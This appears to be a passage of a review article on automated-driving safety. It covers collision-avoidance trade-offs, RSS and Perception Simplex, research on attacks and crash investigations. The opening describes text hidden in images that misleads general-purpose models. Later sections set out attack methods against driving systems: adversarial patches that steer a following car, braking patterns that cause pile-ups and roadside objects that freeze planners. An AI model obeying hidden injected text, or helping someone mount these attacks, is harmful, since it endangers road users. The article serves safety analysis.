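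Newer general-purpose models are still vulnerable. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), which did not test driving, found that text hidden in images misled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in 47% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. None of the defences it tested (telling the model to treat images as data, blurring the image, and extracting the text separately) brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models, even though the attacker had not adapted to them. OpenAI has acknowledged that such attacks can probably never be ruled out completely, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

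Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD², that runs alongside the driving model and checks for disturbed cameras. It looks for inconsistencies between three cameras with overlapping views, and between each camera's current and previous frames. On 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training, it identified every attack and raised no false alarms. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics processor.

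The detector got its perfect score on an easy test. It had trained on the same three kinds of attack in the same simulator, and the attacker didn't try to evade it. The test included only 1,780 undisturbed samples. The detector raised no false alarms on them, but even if the samples were independent, its true false-alarm rate could be about one in 600, or one every 30 seconds at 20 frames a second. The detector would probably also miss a CHAI sign, because a printed sign is a real object that looks consistent across cameras and frames.

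## Why a collision-avoidance system can cause a crash

A false detection does harm only if the car acts on it, usually through the collision-avoidance system, which brakes or steers to prevent an imminent crash. Sudden braking or steering can cause a crash where there was no hazard, and an attacker can exploit that. The system can also cause a crash when every sensor is working correctly, because it often has to choose between manoeuvres that each carry some danger.

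### When to brake

A car's stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the braking rate. At 25 metres per second (m/s), or 56 mph, with a delay of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), the car travels 12.5 metres before the brakes act and 39 metres while braking, about 52 in all. At half that speed it needs only 16 metres.

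Engineers often measure urgency by the time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a stationary obstacle, the shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent a crash is the stopping distance divided by the speed, or t + v/2a. In this example that is 2.1 seconds at 25 m/s and 1.3 seconds at 12.5 m/s, so a system that always braked at 1.5 seconds would be too late on a motorway and slightly early in town. Time to collision also does not capture the danger of following too closely. When a car follows another at the same speed, the gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite even if the cars are two metres apart.

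These formulas assume that the obstacle is real, but the system has only a probability p that it is. Let C_false be the cost of braking for nothing and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_false, and not braking has an expected cost of p·C_miss. The car should therefore brake when p·C_miss is greater than (1 − p)·C_false, which rearranges to

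p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If missing a real hazard is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%.

A system that follows this rule can still be wrong most of the times it brakes, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car meets one real emergency per 100,000 miles, always detects it, and has one false alarm per 10,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles it makes eleven emergency stops, and ten of them are false. Halving the false alarms would still leave five false stops out of six.

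The system may be set correctly despite those ten false stops, because each alarm has a one-in-eleven chance of being real, about 9%, which is well above the 1% threshold. Ignoring the alarms would make sense only if a missed hazard were less than ten times as harmful as a needless stop. That ratio depends on the traffic, since a needless stop does little harm on an empty road but a great deal with a lorry close behind. An attacker who can trigger a false alarm can choose a moment when stopping is dangerous.

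Waiting for more data makes p more accurate, but a car moving at 25 m/s travels 25 metres during a one-second wait, almost half its stopping distance. Uber had programmed a one-second delay of this kind into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

### A needless stop and the car behind

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 15 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. By that time the front car has slowed to 13 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by ½ × 8 × 1.5² = 9 metres, to 6 metres. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the rear car keeps closing at 12 m/s (27 mph) and hits the front car half a second later, two seconds after the front car began braking.

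The rear driver was following too closely. If both cars braked equally hard, he needed a gap of 37.5 metres, the distance he covers while reacting. Traffic law would usually hold him responsible. But many drivers follow at 15 metres, and this crash would not have happened without the false alarm.

The risk of a rear-end crash depends heavily on how hard and how long the front car brakes. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver behind still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below 6 metres. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² but releases the brakes after half a second, when new sensor data shows an empty road, the cars stay at least 9 metres apart. But the front car needs full braking to stop for a real pedestrian. From 25 m/s, it takes 78 metres to stop at 4 m/s² and 39 metres at 8 m/s² (ignoring the delay in both cases), so a car that always braked gently to protect the driver behind would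 hit people it could have avoided.

### Braking and steering share the same grip

Tyres can push a car backwards, sideways or both at once, but their total grip is limited. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that any force used to turn the car reduces the force left to stop it. As an approximation, the braking and sideways accelerations obey

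√(a_brake² + a_side²) ≤ μg

where μ measures the friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the limit is 8 m/s², a car braking at 8 cannot steer at all. A car braking at 6.4 still has 4.8 for steering, so giving up a fifth of the braking frees more than half of the grip for a turn.

At high speed, steering can avoid an obstacle that braking cannot. To move sideways by a distance y and straighten up, a car needs at least 2√(y/a) seconds, where a is now its sideways acceleration. A shift of 2 metres at 8 m/s² takes one second, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 25 metres. Stopping takes 39 metres. The two distances are equal at 16 m/s (36 mph), and below that speed braking needs less room. In practice, steering needs more distance than this calculation gives, because tyres take time to build up sideways force, and it works only if the car has an empty space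 to move into.

Switching late between braking and swerving can be worse than doing either alone. If a car's emergency brakes come on at full strength halfway through a swerve, the tyres have little grip left for turning. The car then continues nearly straight and may still hit the obstacle while partly in the next lane.

### Two controllers in one car

That kind of interruption can happen when a car has a main planner and a separate emergency layer, which designers add to catch the planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner finds a gap in the next lane and begins to steer around a stopped lorry. The emergency layer, which detects only that the lorry is close ahead, then brakes fully, although either steering or braking would be reasonable alone.

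The designer has to decide which controller has priority. An emergency layer that always overrides the planner can spoil good manoeuvres, but one that never overrides it is useless when the planner is wrong. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule between these extremes and illustrates it with a deer that jumps in front of the car. The emergency layer brakes while the main system has not detected the deer. Once the main system detects it, the emergency layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the emergency layer is too simple to compare the two.

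This rule depends on steady detection. If the main system detected the deer in one frame and lost it in the next, control could pass back and forth between the two layers, with the brakes going on and off.

### Two vehicles that both swerve

When two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, they pass safely if each moves to its own right. If one moves to its right and the other to its left, they are still heading for each other. Two systems that each chose a side independently and at random would remain on a collision course half the time.

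Airliners solve this problem by having their collision-avoidance units exchange radio messages before advising the pilots, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. This works only if both crews comply. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after both descended. One crew was following its unit's advice, while the other was following an air traffic controller's orders instead of its own unit's advice to climb.

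Cars generally have no equivalent link, and much of the traffic around a driverless car is human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who could not take part in one. Cars also have less room to manoeuvre than aircraft, with kerbs and parked vehicles on either side.

Swerving to avoid a crash can also create an emergency for another driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car that swerves at the last moment around a stopped one. The car behind had kept a proper distance from the car that swerved, but the stopped car is now directly ahead. It may be too close to stop and unable to swerve because another car is alongside.

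### When stopping is not safe

When an automated driving system cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Whether this is safe depends on where the car stops. On a motorway, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s needs about 100 metres to stop. A car that stops in its lane just beyond a bend may leave that driver less distance. Stopping on a railway crossing is also dangerous, and moving to the roadside can be too, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath it.

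Koopman and colleagues note that cars and even lorries sometimes slide backwards down icy hills, so a vehicle that brakes to a standstill there may not stay stopped.

Reaching a better place to stop takes time and working sensors, and the fault that triggered the fallback may have disabled those sensors. The designer must therefore weigh a short drive with poor information against an immediate stop in traffic. The choice also affects security, because someone who can trigger the fallback, perhaps by blinding a camera, can partly control where the car stops.

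### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to settle such conflicts by proof is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye. They start from the fact that a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. A guarantee of no crashes is therefore impossible, and they aim instead for a car that never causes one. They formalise five rules:

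- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the minimum safe gap behind another car is

d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max}

where the symbols have these meanings:

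- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_acc is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest that the front car might brake.

The formula covers the worst case these limits allow, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car first speeds up and then brakes at its minimum rate.

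If both braking limits in the rear-end example are 8 m/s² and a_acc is 2 m/s², an automated car that responds in half a second needs a gap of 16 metres, so 15 metres is almost enough. A human driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs 50 metres.

The proof considers each dangerous period separately. A period begins when the gap falls below d_min. The rear car then has ρ seconds to react, after which it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Because the gap was still just large enough when the period began, and the formula for d_min assumes the worst case, the cars cannot collide before the gap is safe or the rear car has stopped. The same reasoning applies to every dangerous period, so the proof covers the whole trip.

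When several cars are nearby, each one limits how much the RSS car may accelerate, and the lowest limit applies. This works only because the limits never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not require a car to speed up when another approaches quickly from behind, because it might then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car in front.

RSS thus resolves the conflict between the car ahead and the car behind by making the rear driver responsible. In the rear-end example, the front car obeys the rules as long as it brakes no harder than b_max, even though there is nothing to brake for. RSS would assign fault for that crash but would not prevent it. An operator whose cars often braked for obstacles that weren't there could therefore have many rear-end crashes without being at fault under RSS.

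RSS has oncoming cars follow a shared convention instead of exchanging messages as aircraft do. Both cars brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. A car must also swerve when another car breaks the rules, if swerving would prevent the crash without breaching its duties to anyone else. But it plans the swerve assuming that the other car will carry on as before, which is wrong if the other car swerves too.

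### What the RSS proof leaves out

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports the central argument with a machine-checked proof that cars which follow the RSS rules do not collide along the direction of the lane. The claims about blame are less well supported. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the rules are not written in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) finds that once delays enter the model, two cars can disagree about when a situation became dangerous. The assignment of blame depends on that moment, and it is not obvious that every crash has one.

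Koopman and colleagues, whose work Intel funded while it owned Mobileye, found a gap in the distance formula. It compares where the two cars stop, but they can collide before either stops. Suppose the front car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², while the rear car travels at 30 m/s, responds in half a second without accelerating and brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 21.25 metres. But the rear car gains 23.5 metres on the front car before their speeds are equal, so they crash even though their calculated stopping positions don't overlap. The original proof assumed that the front car had the better brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for when the rear car has the better brakes.

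A harder problem is that the formula needs values that the car does not have. Tyres, brakes and road surfaces vary, and the car ahead may brake on cleared tarmac while the one behind slides on ice. In the conditions Koopman and colleagues considered, the required gap at 25 m/s ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. A 727-metre gap would be impractical on a summer day, but any smaller value relies on an assumption that could be false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off and want regulators to set the values.

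Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain into many small ones, such as "dry, flat motorway" or "possible ice on a hill", and proving a safe distance for each. The uncertainty is then whether the car has selected the right domain. They concede that this may look like just moving the uncertainty, but argue that it lets the car use context. If a ball rolls into the street, the car can switch to a domain in which a child is likely to follow and slow right down. They left the mathematics of switching to later work.

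How cautious a car should be about hidden pedestrians depends on context. RSS requires a car to allow for people it cannot see, except in situations it classes as unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the car to drive on the assumption that a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly run out. Under that assumption, a car that struck a child in circumstances like those in Santa Monica might not be responsible. Regulators could set a stricter assumption near schools, but the proof does not establish how strict it should be.

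Mobileye has also adapted RSS to preventive braking in cars with human drivers. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), the guarantee of safety holds when everyone on the road follows the rules.

All these guarantees cover the car's decisions, not its perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that hardware and software work without error, and rely on at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object. If a false obstacle appears close ahead, RSS requires the car to brake, and if an attack hides a pedestrian, RSS does not restrict the car's motion to protect her. A shift in distance is harder to notice. False lidar points that agree with the camera image could make a car 14 metres ahead appear to be 19 metres away, so the unsafe gap in the example above would appear safe. The car would then follow the rules exactly and still be too close. The second sensing system does not prevent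 this if an attacker can mislead both at once.

### A simple checker beside a complex planner

Perception Simplex deals with errors in perception, whereas RSS assumes that perception is correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that nobody can yet verify a neural network well enough to trust it with avoiding collisions. They keep the network for ordinary driving and add a checker simple enough to analyse mathematically.

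The checker uses only lidar and geometry. It moves up each vertical column of lidar points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and a change of more than 10 degrees indicates an obstacle. The checker does not identify the obstacle, because the car must avoid any solid object in its path. This simplicity let Bansal and colleagues prove how tall an object must be for the checker to detect it at a given distance.

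The car brakes if the checker finds an obstacle that is missing from the main system's list of objects and that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop. Braking is guaranteed to be enough only below a speed of

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking rate, L is the longest computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. The formula is the stopping-distance equation solved for speed.

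In the researchers' simulation, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 m/s (40 mph). A car at that speed stops in about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but the checker was certain to detect an object 0.75 metres high, the height they used for the back of a saloon car, only within about 21 metres. The delay was optimistic, since their own timings for the checker's two parts add up to as much as 0.048 seconds, but using that figure lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

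Bansal and colleagues tested the checker on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. It detected 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data and 10 to the checker splitting one vehicle into two boxes, so they concluded that the checker had missed none. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged those 163 cases themselves, and the totals count the same objects repeatedly across successive frames.

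In a simulation, a car approached a stationary vehicle that its main system failed to detect. The car with the checker did as well as one that braked from the first instant when travelling below the speed limit, but crashed more often above it.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child running across the road. Bad weather also lowers the speed at which it holds. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. With their other settings unchanged, the safe speed would fall to about 12 m/s in haze and under 4 m/s in dense fog.

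Some attacks should fail against this design. An object whose shape misleads a neural network is still solid, so the checker should detect it if its surface reflects the laser. Bansal and colleagues exclude attacks on the lidar itself. If an attacker removes an obstacle's lidar points, the checker misses the obstacle as well, and the car depends on whatever the main system can detect with its cameras.

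False lidar points could make the car less safe than it would be without the checker. A main system with camera-lidar fusion may reject a phantom car, but the checker has no camera. The checker detects an obstacle, finds no match in the main system's list and brakes. The rule that makes it brake for obstacles the neural network missed also makes it brake for phantoms the network correctly rejected. At 25 m/s with a car 15 metres behind, that could cause the rear-end crash described earlier.

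### Verified evasive manoeuvres

Because RSS relies mainly on braking and Perception Simplex can only brake, some researchers have turned to swerving, using software that checks the manoeuvre before the car attempts it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes one such check. The software calculates every place that other road users could reach in the next few moments and looks for a path that avoids all of those places. Like RSS, it ignores behaviour for which the other road user alone would be responsible. The guarantee that the path is clear lasts for one or two seconds.

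A guarantee covering a longer period would leave the car almost no path to take. If a standing pedestrian can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction, she could be anywhere within one metre of her starting point after one second and within four metres after two. The area she might occupy after two seconds is wider than a traffic lane.

In *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions*, Arab, Khaleghi and colleagues (2024) propose letting a car swerve aggressively only when ordinary fallback manoeuvres fail and serious harm is otherwise inevitable. In their example, a scooter rider suddenly blocks the path of a fast-moving car. Swerving might damage the car or other property but lower the risk of killing someone. They rate such scenarios by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how well the car can control it. This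 method lists risks before anyone builds the system, but it does not prove that a given swerve is safe.

Their condition that harm must be otherwise inevitable is also hard to apply, because the car has to predict in a fraction of a second whether braking will fail. If it waits until the prediction is certain, there may be no room left to swerve.

The steering itself still has to improve. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to dodge oncoming cars in a simulated race, then ran it on a one-tenth-scale car. At a model intersection, the best version avoided 80% of collisions with a car from the right, 70% from the left and 60% head-on. A conventional method that recalculates the best path at every step avoided 70%, 60% and 10%.

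There were only ten trials for each direction, so the differences for side collisions are one trial each. The head-on result is more convincing, but the reason for it is unclear. Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute it to the network's speed, since the network computes a command in 0.2 milliseconds and the conventional method takes 13. But even if both small cars were moving at 1 m/s, the gap between them would shrink by less than 3 centimetres in 13 milliseconds. The conventional method also used a simplified model of the car's motion, which may matter more. Nobody has formally verified the network, and at 1 m/s the car was probably far from the limit of its tyres' grip.

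False data is more dangerous when a car can swerve than when it can only brake, because a phantom obstacle could send it into the next lane or off the road. If a needless swerve is ten times as bad as a needless stop, and a missed hazard is still 99 times as bad as that stop, then by the braking rule the car should swerve only if the probability of a hazard is at least 9%, compared with 1% for braking. Arab and colleagues assume that perception is highly reliable and leave sensor failures out of their analysis. Verification also depends on that assumption, because the software checks the escape path against the objects the car has detected. If an attack hides a cyclist in the next lane, a swerve into her will pass the check.

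## Simulations of road users who exploit a car's caution

Some attacks use no false data and work even when the car detects every object correctly. They exploit the planner's rules about how much room to leave and whom to wait for. Somebody who knows those rules can place ordinary objects, or drive in a certain way, to cause a needless stop or a crash. People who obstruct robotaxis on real streets also rely on the planner's caution. Researchers look for these weaknesses mainly in simulation, where a program can try thousands of situations without endangering anyone.

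### Roadside objects that stop a car for good

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, built a program called PlanFuzz that searches for harmless objects that make a planner stop or give up a manoeuvre. The program needs a way to recognise a needless stop, since stopping for a box in the middle of the lane is correct. The researchers therefore wrote rules, which they call planning invariants, based on driving norms such as those in a driver's handbook. For a car following its lane, the rule is roughly

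(every added object is harmless) → the car does not stop

A box is harmless if it lies entirely outside the lane. A pedestrian is harmless if she is off the road and not heading onto it, and another vehicle is harmless if it is only following the car or its path does not affect the car's.

PlanFuzz starts from one moment in a simulated drive and adds objects at random. It moves any object that breaks the rule to the nearest permitted place, then runs the planner. If the planner does not stop, PlanFuzz measures how close it came to stopping by comparing the values that the planner's code uses to make that decision. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters and recombines them, and runs the planner again. The method requires the planner's source code, so it suits developers better than outside attackers.

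One fault that PlanFuzz found in Baidu Apollo makes the car treat an empty lane as blocked. Apollo keeps a margin of 0.4 metres from every stationary object. In a lane 2.7 metres wide, with a box just outside each edge, the margins leave 1.9 metres, which is too narrow for the 2.11-metre-wide car. If the road has only one lane, the car stops and does not start again, although it would clear each box by about 30 centimetres if it drove down the centre.

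Wan and colleagues tested three planners, from Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, and found nine faults. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one made it abandon a lane change and never reach its destination, and one caused an emergency stop. For example, Apollo waits at a four-way stop for vehicles that arrived first, and it treated bicycles parked off the road as waiting vehicles. It also treated a car following behind as if it were in the next lane.

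PlanFuzz gave each planner the objects' true positions, so perception errors could not have caused the faults. The researchers then ran three of the faults through the complete driving software in a simulator. In the Autoware test, the car was still stopped in front of an empty lane after about 30 minutes. They also drove a real car by hand through a marked lane in a car park, between a cardboard box and a bin, and fed its lidar data to Autoware. The software detected both objects and produced a decision to stop in every frame. This confirms that real sensor data can trigger the fault, though the software did not control the car.

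Wan and colleagues report no false positives, though this result depends on accepting their rules. Waiting forever for a parked bicycle is plainly a mistake, but stopping for a pedestrian who stands still beside a crossing is less clearly one, because she may be about to step out and a careful human driver might stop too.

Only one of the nine faults looks like an ordinary programming error. The other eight come from margins or judgements that are too cautious, and relaxing them could make the car hit things it now avoids. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks at low speed. A car could then pass between the two boxes at walking pace but would still need a wide margin at 50 km/h. They left the design of such a margin to later work.

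### A lead car that makes the cars behind it crash

An attacker can also exploit a car's response to the vehicle ahead. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, simulated four cars in one lane of a motorway too busy for anyone to change lanes. The attacker drove the first. The other three used adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance function that sets each car's acceleration by

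a = K_p(gap − d) + K_v(v_front − v_own)

where d is the gap the car tries to keep, v_front and v_own are the speeds of the car ahead and the car itself, and K_p and K_v set how strongly it reacts. The car brakes when the gap is too short or the car ahead is slower. Each car reacts only to the one directly in front, so a change in the attacker's speed passes down the line.

An optimisation program searched for patterns of acceleration and braking that let the attacker make two of the cars behind it collide while staying clear itself. In the most successful patterns, the attacker opened a gap, let the cars behind speed up to close it, and then braked hard. In earlier tests with simpler patterns, the colliding cars differed in speed by 6 to 9 km/h on average and by up to 25 km/h.

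Success depended heavily on the gap. With the simpler patterns, at gaps of 2 to 4 metres, the first follower often hit the attacker, which counted as a failure. With freely chosen patterns, most successes came at gaps of 7 to 9 metres and few at 11 metres or more, though higher speeds made longer gaps vulnerable too.

These gaps are very short. At 20 m/s (45 mph), a car covers 7 metres in about a third of a second, and the two-second rule requires 40 metres. The RSS formula requires about 13 metres, assuming a half-second response and the same braking and acceleration limits as in the earlier example. The simulated cars were vulnerable largely because they followed too closely. The model also has no separate emergency brake, which might have prevented some of the crashes.

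Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues argue that automated cars are more attractive targets than human drivers because their reactions are predictable. A pattern that works on one car should work on every car with the same software, and the attacker can be more confident of not being hit. The argument is plausible, but they did not test the patterns on human drivers.

### Why the number of crashes found is not a crash rate

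Searching for a failure in this way is called falsification. It needs only one input that makes the system fail, whereas verification requires proof that the system is safe for every possible input. A crash found this way proves that the failure exists under the simulator's assumptions about brakes, tyres, sensors and other drivers, but it does not show how often the failure would occur on a road.

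In *D4+*, the number of successful attacks found depended on the search method as well as on the simulated cars. For cars starting from rest, one method found 1,594 successful attacks and another found 369, although both used the same cars and the same number of trials. The first concentrated on patterns that had already worked, while the second spread its trials more widely. To estimate crash rates from adversarial scenarios, researchers would also need to know how often each scenario arises in traffic.

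A search that finds no faults is also weak evidence of safety. Wan and colleagues point out that PlanFuzz can get stuck before it reaches a fault, or miss one that appears only on a type of road its recordings don't include.

### How far a pile-up spreads

An earlier model gives a simple formula for how many cars a chain collision can involve. Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, considered a line of cars approaching an obstacle, each driver braking only after the car in front does. The number of cars that crash, λ, satisfies

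λ < (v²/2μg)/(b − vδ)

where v is the cars' speed, b is the gap between them, δ is each driver's reaction time, and μ and g again stand for tyre friction and gravity. The numerator is the braking distance. The denominator is the part of the gap that remains after the driver has reacted, and each car further back has one more such remainder in which to stop.

At 130 km/h, with cars two seconds apart, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a friction coefficient of μ = 0.7, about five cars crash. If each driver reacts 0.4 seconds later, the number rises to about 26. When the reaction time equals the gap between cars, the formula's denominator is zero and the number of cars that crash has no limit.

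Groza modelled a line of cars that had all been hacked, so that their brake lights came on late or their speedometers showed too low a speed. Unlike *D4+*, the model does not describe one outside driver who speeds up and slows down. It does show why the gap matters so much in both cases, since quick reactions help little if cars also follow more closely. An automated car that reacted in half a second at 130 km/h, two seconds behind the car ahead, would limit the crash to one car. But at 20 m/s with a 7-metre gap, even a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would allow a pile-up of almost 30 cars.

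### Leading a car to the wrong destination

The lead car in *D4+* influenced the others only by its speed. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a screen to the back of a lead car to divert the car behind from its route. The screen shows false images, called adversarial patches, but the attack also depends on the attacker's driving. The lead car stays about 12 metres ahead and takes the route that the attacker wants the victim to follow. A rear camera tracks the victim, and software switches between patches designed to steer it left, right or straight on. If the victim starts to turn back towards its own route, the screen shows a patch that counters the turn.

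The researchers tested two end-to-end driving agents, TCP and the vision-language model SimLingo, in simulation. Each agent reached the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Across both agents, the attack succeeded on 25 of 26 routes with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. If the chance of losing the victim stayed the same at each junction, about 40% of attacks would succeed over ten junctions. That estimate may be too low because some failures came from simulator crashes.

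The TCP result seems to conflict with that of Wong and colleagues, who found that a patch could not pull TCP off course because the agent corrected itself towards the next GPS point. Their patch stayed in one place, whereas Sun and colleagues' screen remained in view and changed in response to the car's movements. The two teams may also have used different versions of TCP, and Sun and colleagues do not state whether theirs applied this GPS correction. Their main results also lack a control test in which the lead car drove the same route with a blank screen, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the patches and how much from the victim's tendency to follow a car.

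A small indoor trial used two model cars, with a phone as the screen and TCP steering the car behind under an instruction to go straight. In one room, the patches turned the steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and then 13.1 degrees to the right. In another, they turned it 10 degrees to the right. Because the phone showed a fixed sequence of patches, the trial tested whether they could steer a physical vehicle, but not whether an attacker could keep correcting a car's course through several junctions.

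### An attacker that learns to collide

PlanFuzz and *D4+* search for a fixed arrangement or a fixed pattern of driving. An attacker can also be a learned driver that reacts to the car it is attacking. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed training one by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. They described three possible goals: hitting the tested car, making it hit something else, and pushing it off its intended path. Their experiment covered only the first. At each step, the attacker's reward was

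R = 200η − d

where η is 1 if there has been a collision and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance between the two cars. The second term rewards the attacker for getting closer even before it has managed to hit anything.

They compared two ways of avoiding collisions in TORCS, a racing simulator. One car used model-predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the car's motion and picks the best action. The other used a policy learned by reinforcement learning. The results are averages over 100 runs.

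| Measure | Model-predictive car | Learned car |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes before the attacker's results settled | 470 | 890 |
| Attacker's total reward | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Simulated seconds until collision | 22.44 | 51.31 |

Behzadan and Munir conclude that the learned car resists direct collisions better, since the attacker needed more training and took more than twice as long to hit it. But the attacker also earned more reward against that car, which indicates weaker robustness by their own criteria. Each step gives at most 200 points, so a total of 13,900 requires at least 70 steps with η equal to 1. The reward must therefore have kept accumulating after the first contact, so it is a poor measure of how well a car avoids contact.

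The time to collision is easier to interpret, but it comes from one pair of drivers on a race track. The cars' speeds and racing lines may have affected it as much as their ability to avoid a crash. The experiment also did not check whether either car could have escaped, which is sometimes impossible when another driver is determined to ram it.

### Which crashes the car could have avoided

If a search counts every collision as a success, many of the crashes it finds may reveal nothing wrong with the tested car. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a study in which researchers did this and later judged the pedestrian responsible for some of the collisions.

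The simplest remedy is to exclude certain types of crash. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) uses a language model to write test scenarios, with instructions to leave out head-on collisions and collisions in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind. The second exclusion removes many crashes that the tested car could not have prevented, but also crashes that the car causes by braking for no reason.

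Another approach is to check whether the car had enough warning. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) counts a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the last 60 frames, or about 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. The tested car moved at only 3 m/s, so this was ample time to react. But if detection depends on the car's own software, the rule would excuse the car for hitting a pedestrian its detector had missed.

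Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used a test based on the car's motion. One language model wrote scenarios for a simulator, and a more capable one suggested new directions when the search stalled. They called a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than

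v²/2a + 1.5 metres

with braking a of 6.5 m/s². By this test, 60% of the collisions were avoidable on average. The share was 40% in one set-up and 80% in the other, which used a different rule for the tested car's speed.

The test favours the attacker. At 20 m/s, the formula requires 32 metres of clear road. If another car swerves into the lane half a second before impact, the crash counts as avoidable because the lane was still empty one second before impact, when the tested car had no reason to brake. A car hit from behind on an open road would also count. The formula omits reaction time, and a half-second reaction would add 10 metres at that speed. Ghazal and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds themselves, and they treat the result as only weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct.

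A yes-or-no test also doesn't measure how hard the crash would have been to avoid. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) instead compares scenarios by whether avoiding the crash would take a quick reaction, a narrow path between obstacles, or both. Failing with plenty of time and space is a more serious fault than failing when only a perfect swerve would have avoided the crash.

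The answer also depends on how long before the crash the analysis starts. The Santa Monica taxi might have had room to stop if it had approached more slowly, so researchers would have to decide what speed was reasonable before calling that crash avoidable.

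## What crash investigations found about braking decisions

After a real crash, investigators can recover the car's logs and reconstruct what it detected, what it predicted and when it braked, whereas in a simulation researchers choose how the brakes, sensors and other drivers behave. Two crashes with pedestrians, in Arizona in 2018 and California in 2023, have unusually detailed public records. The car in Arizona waited when it should have braked, and the car in California stopped but then drove on when it should have stayed still. Evidence about the opposite error, braking unnecessarily, comes mainly from complaints by drivers of ordinary cars.

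### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to list how the system labelled the woman and predicted her path over time.

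| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
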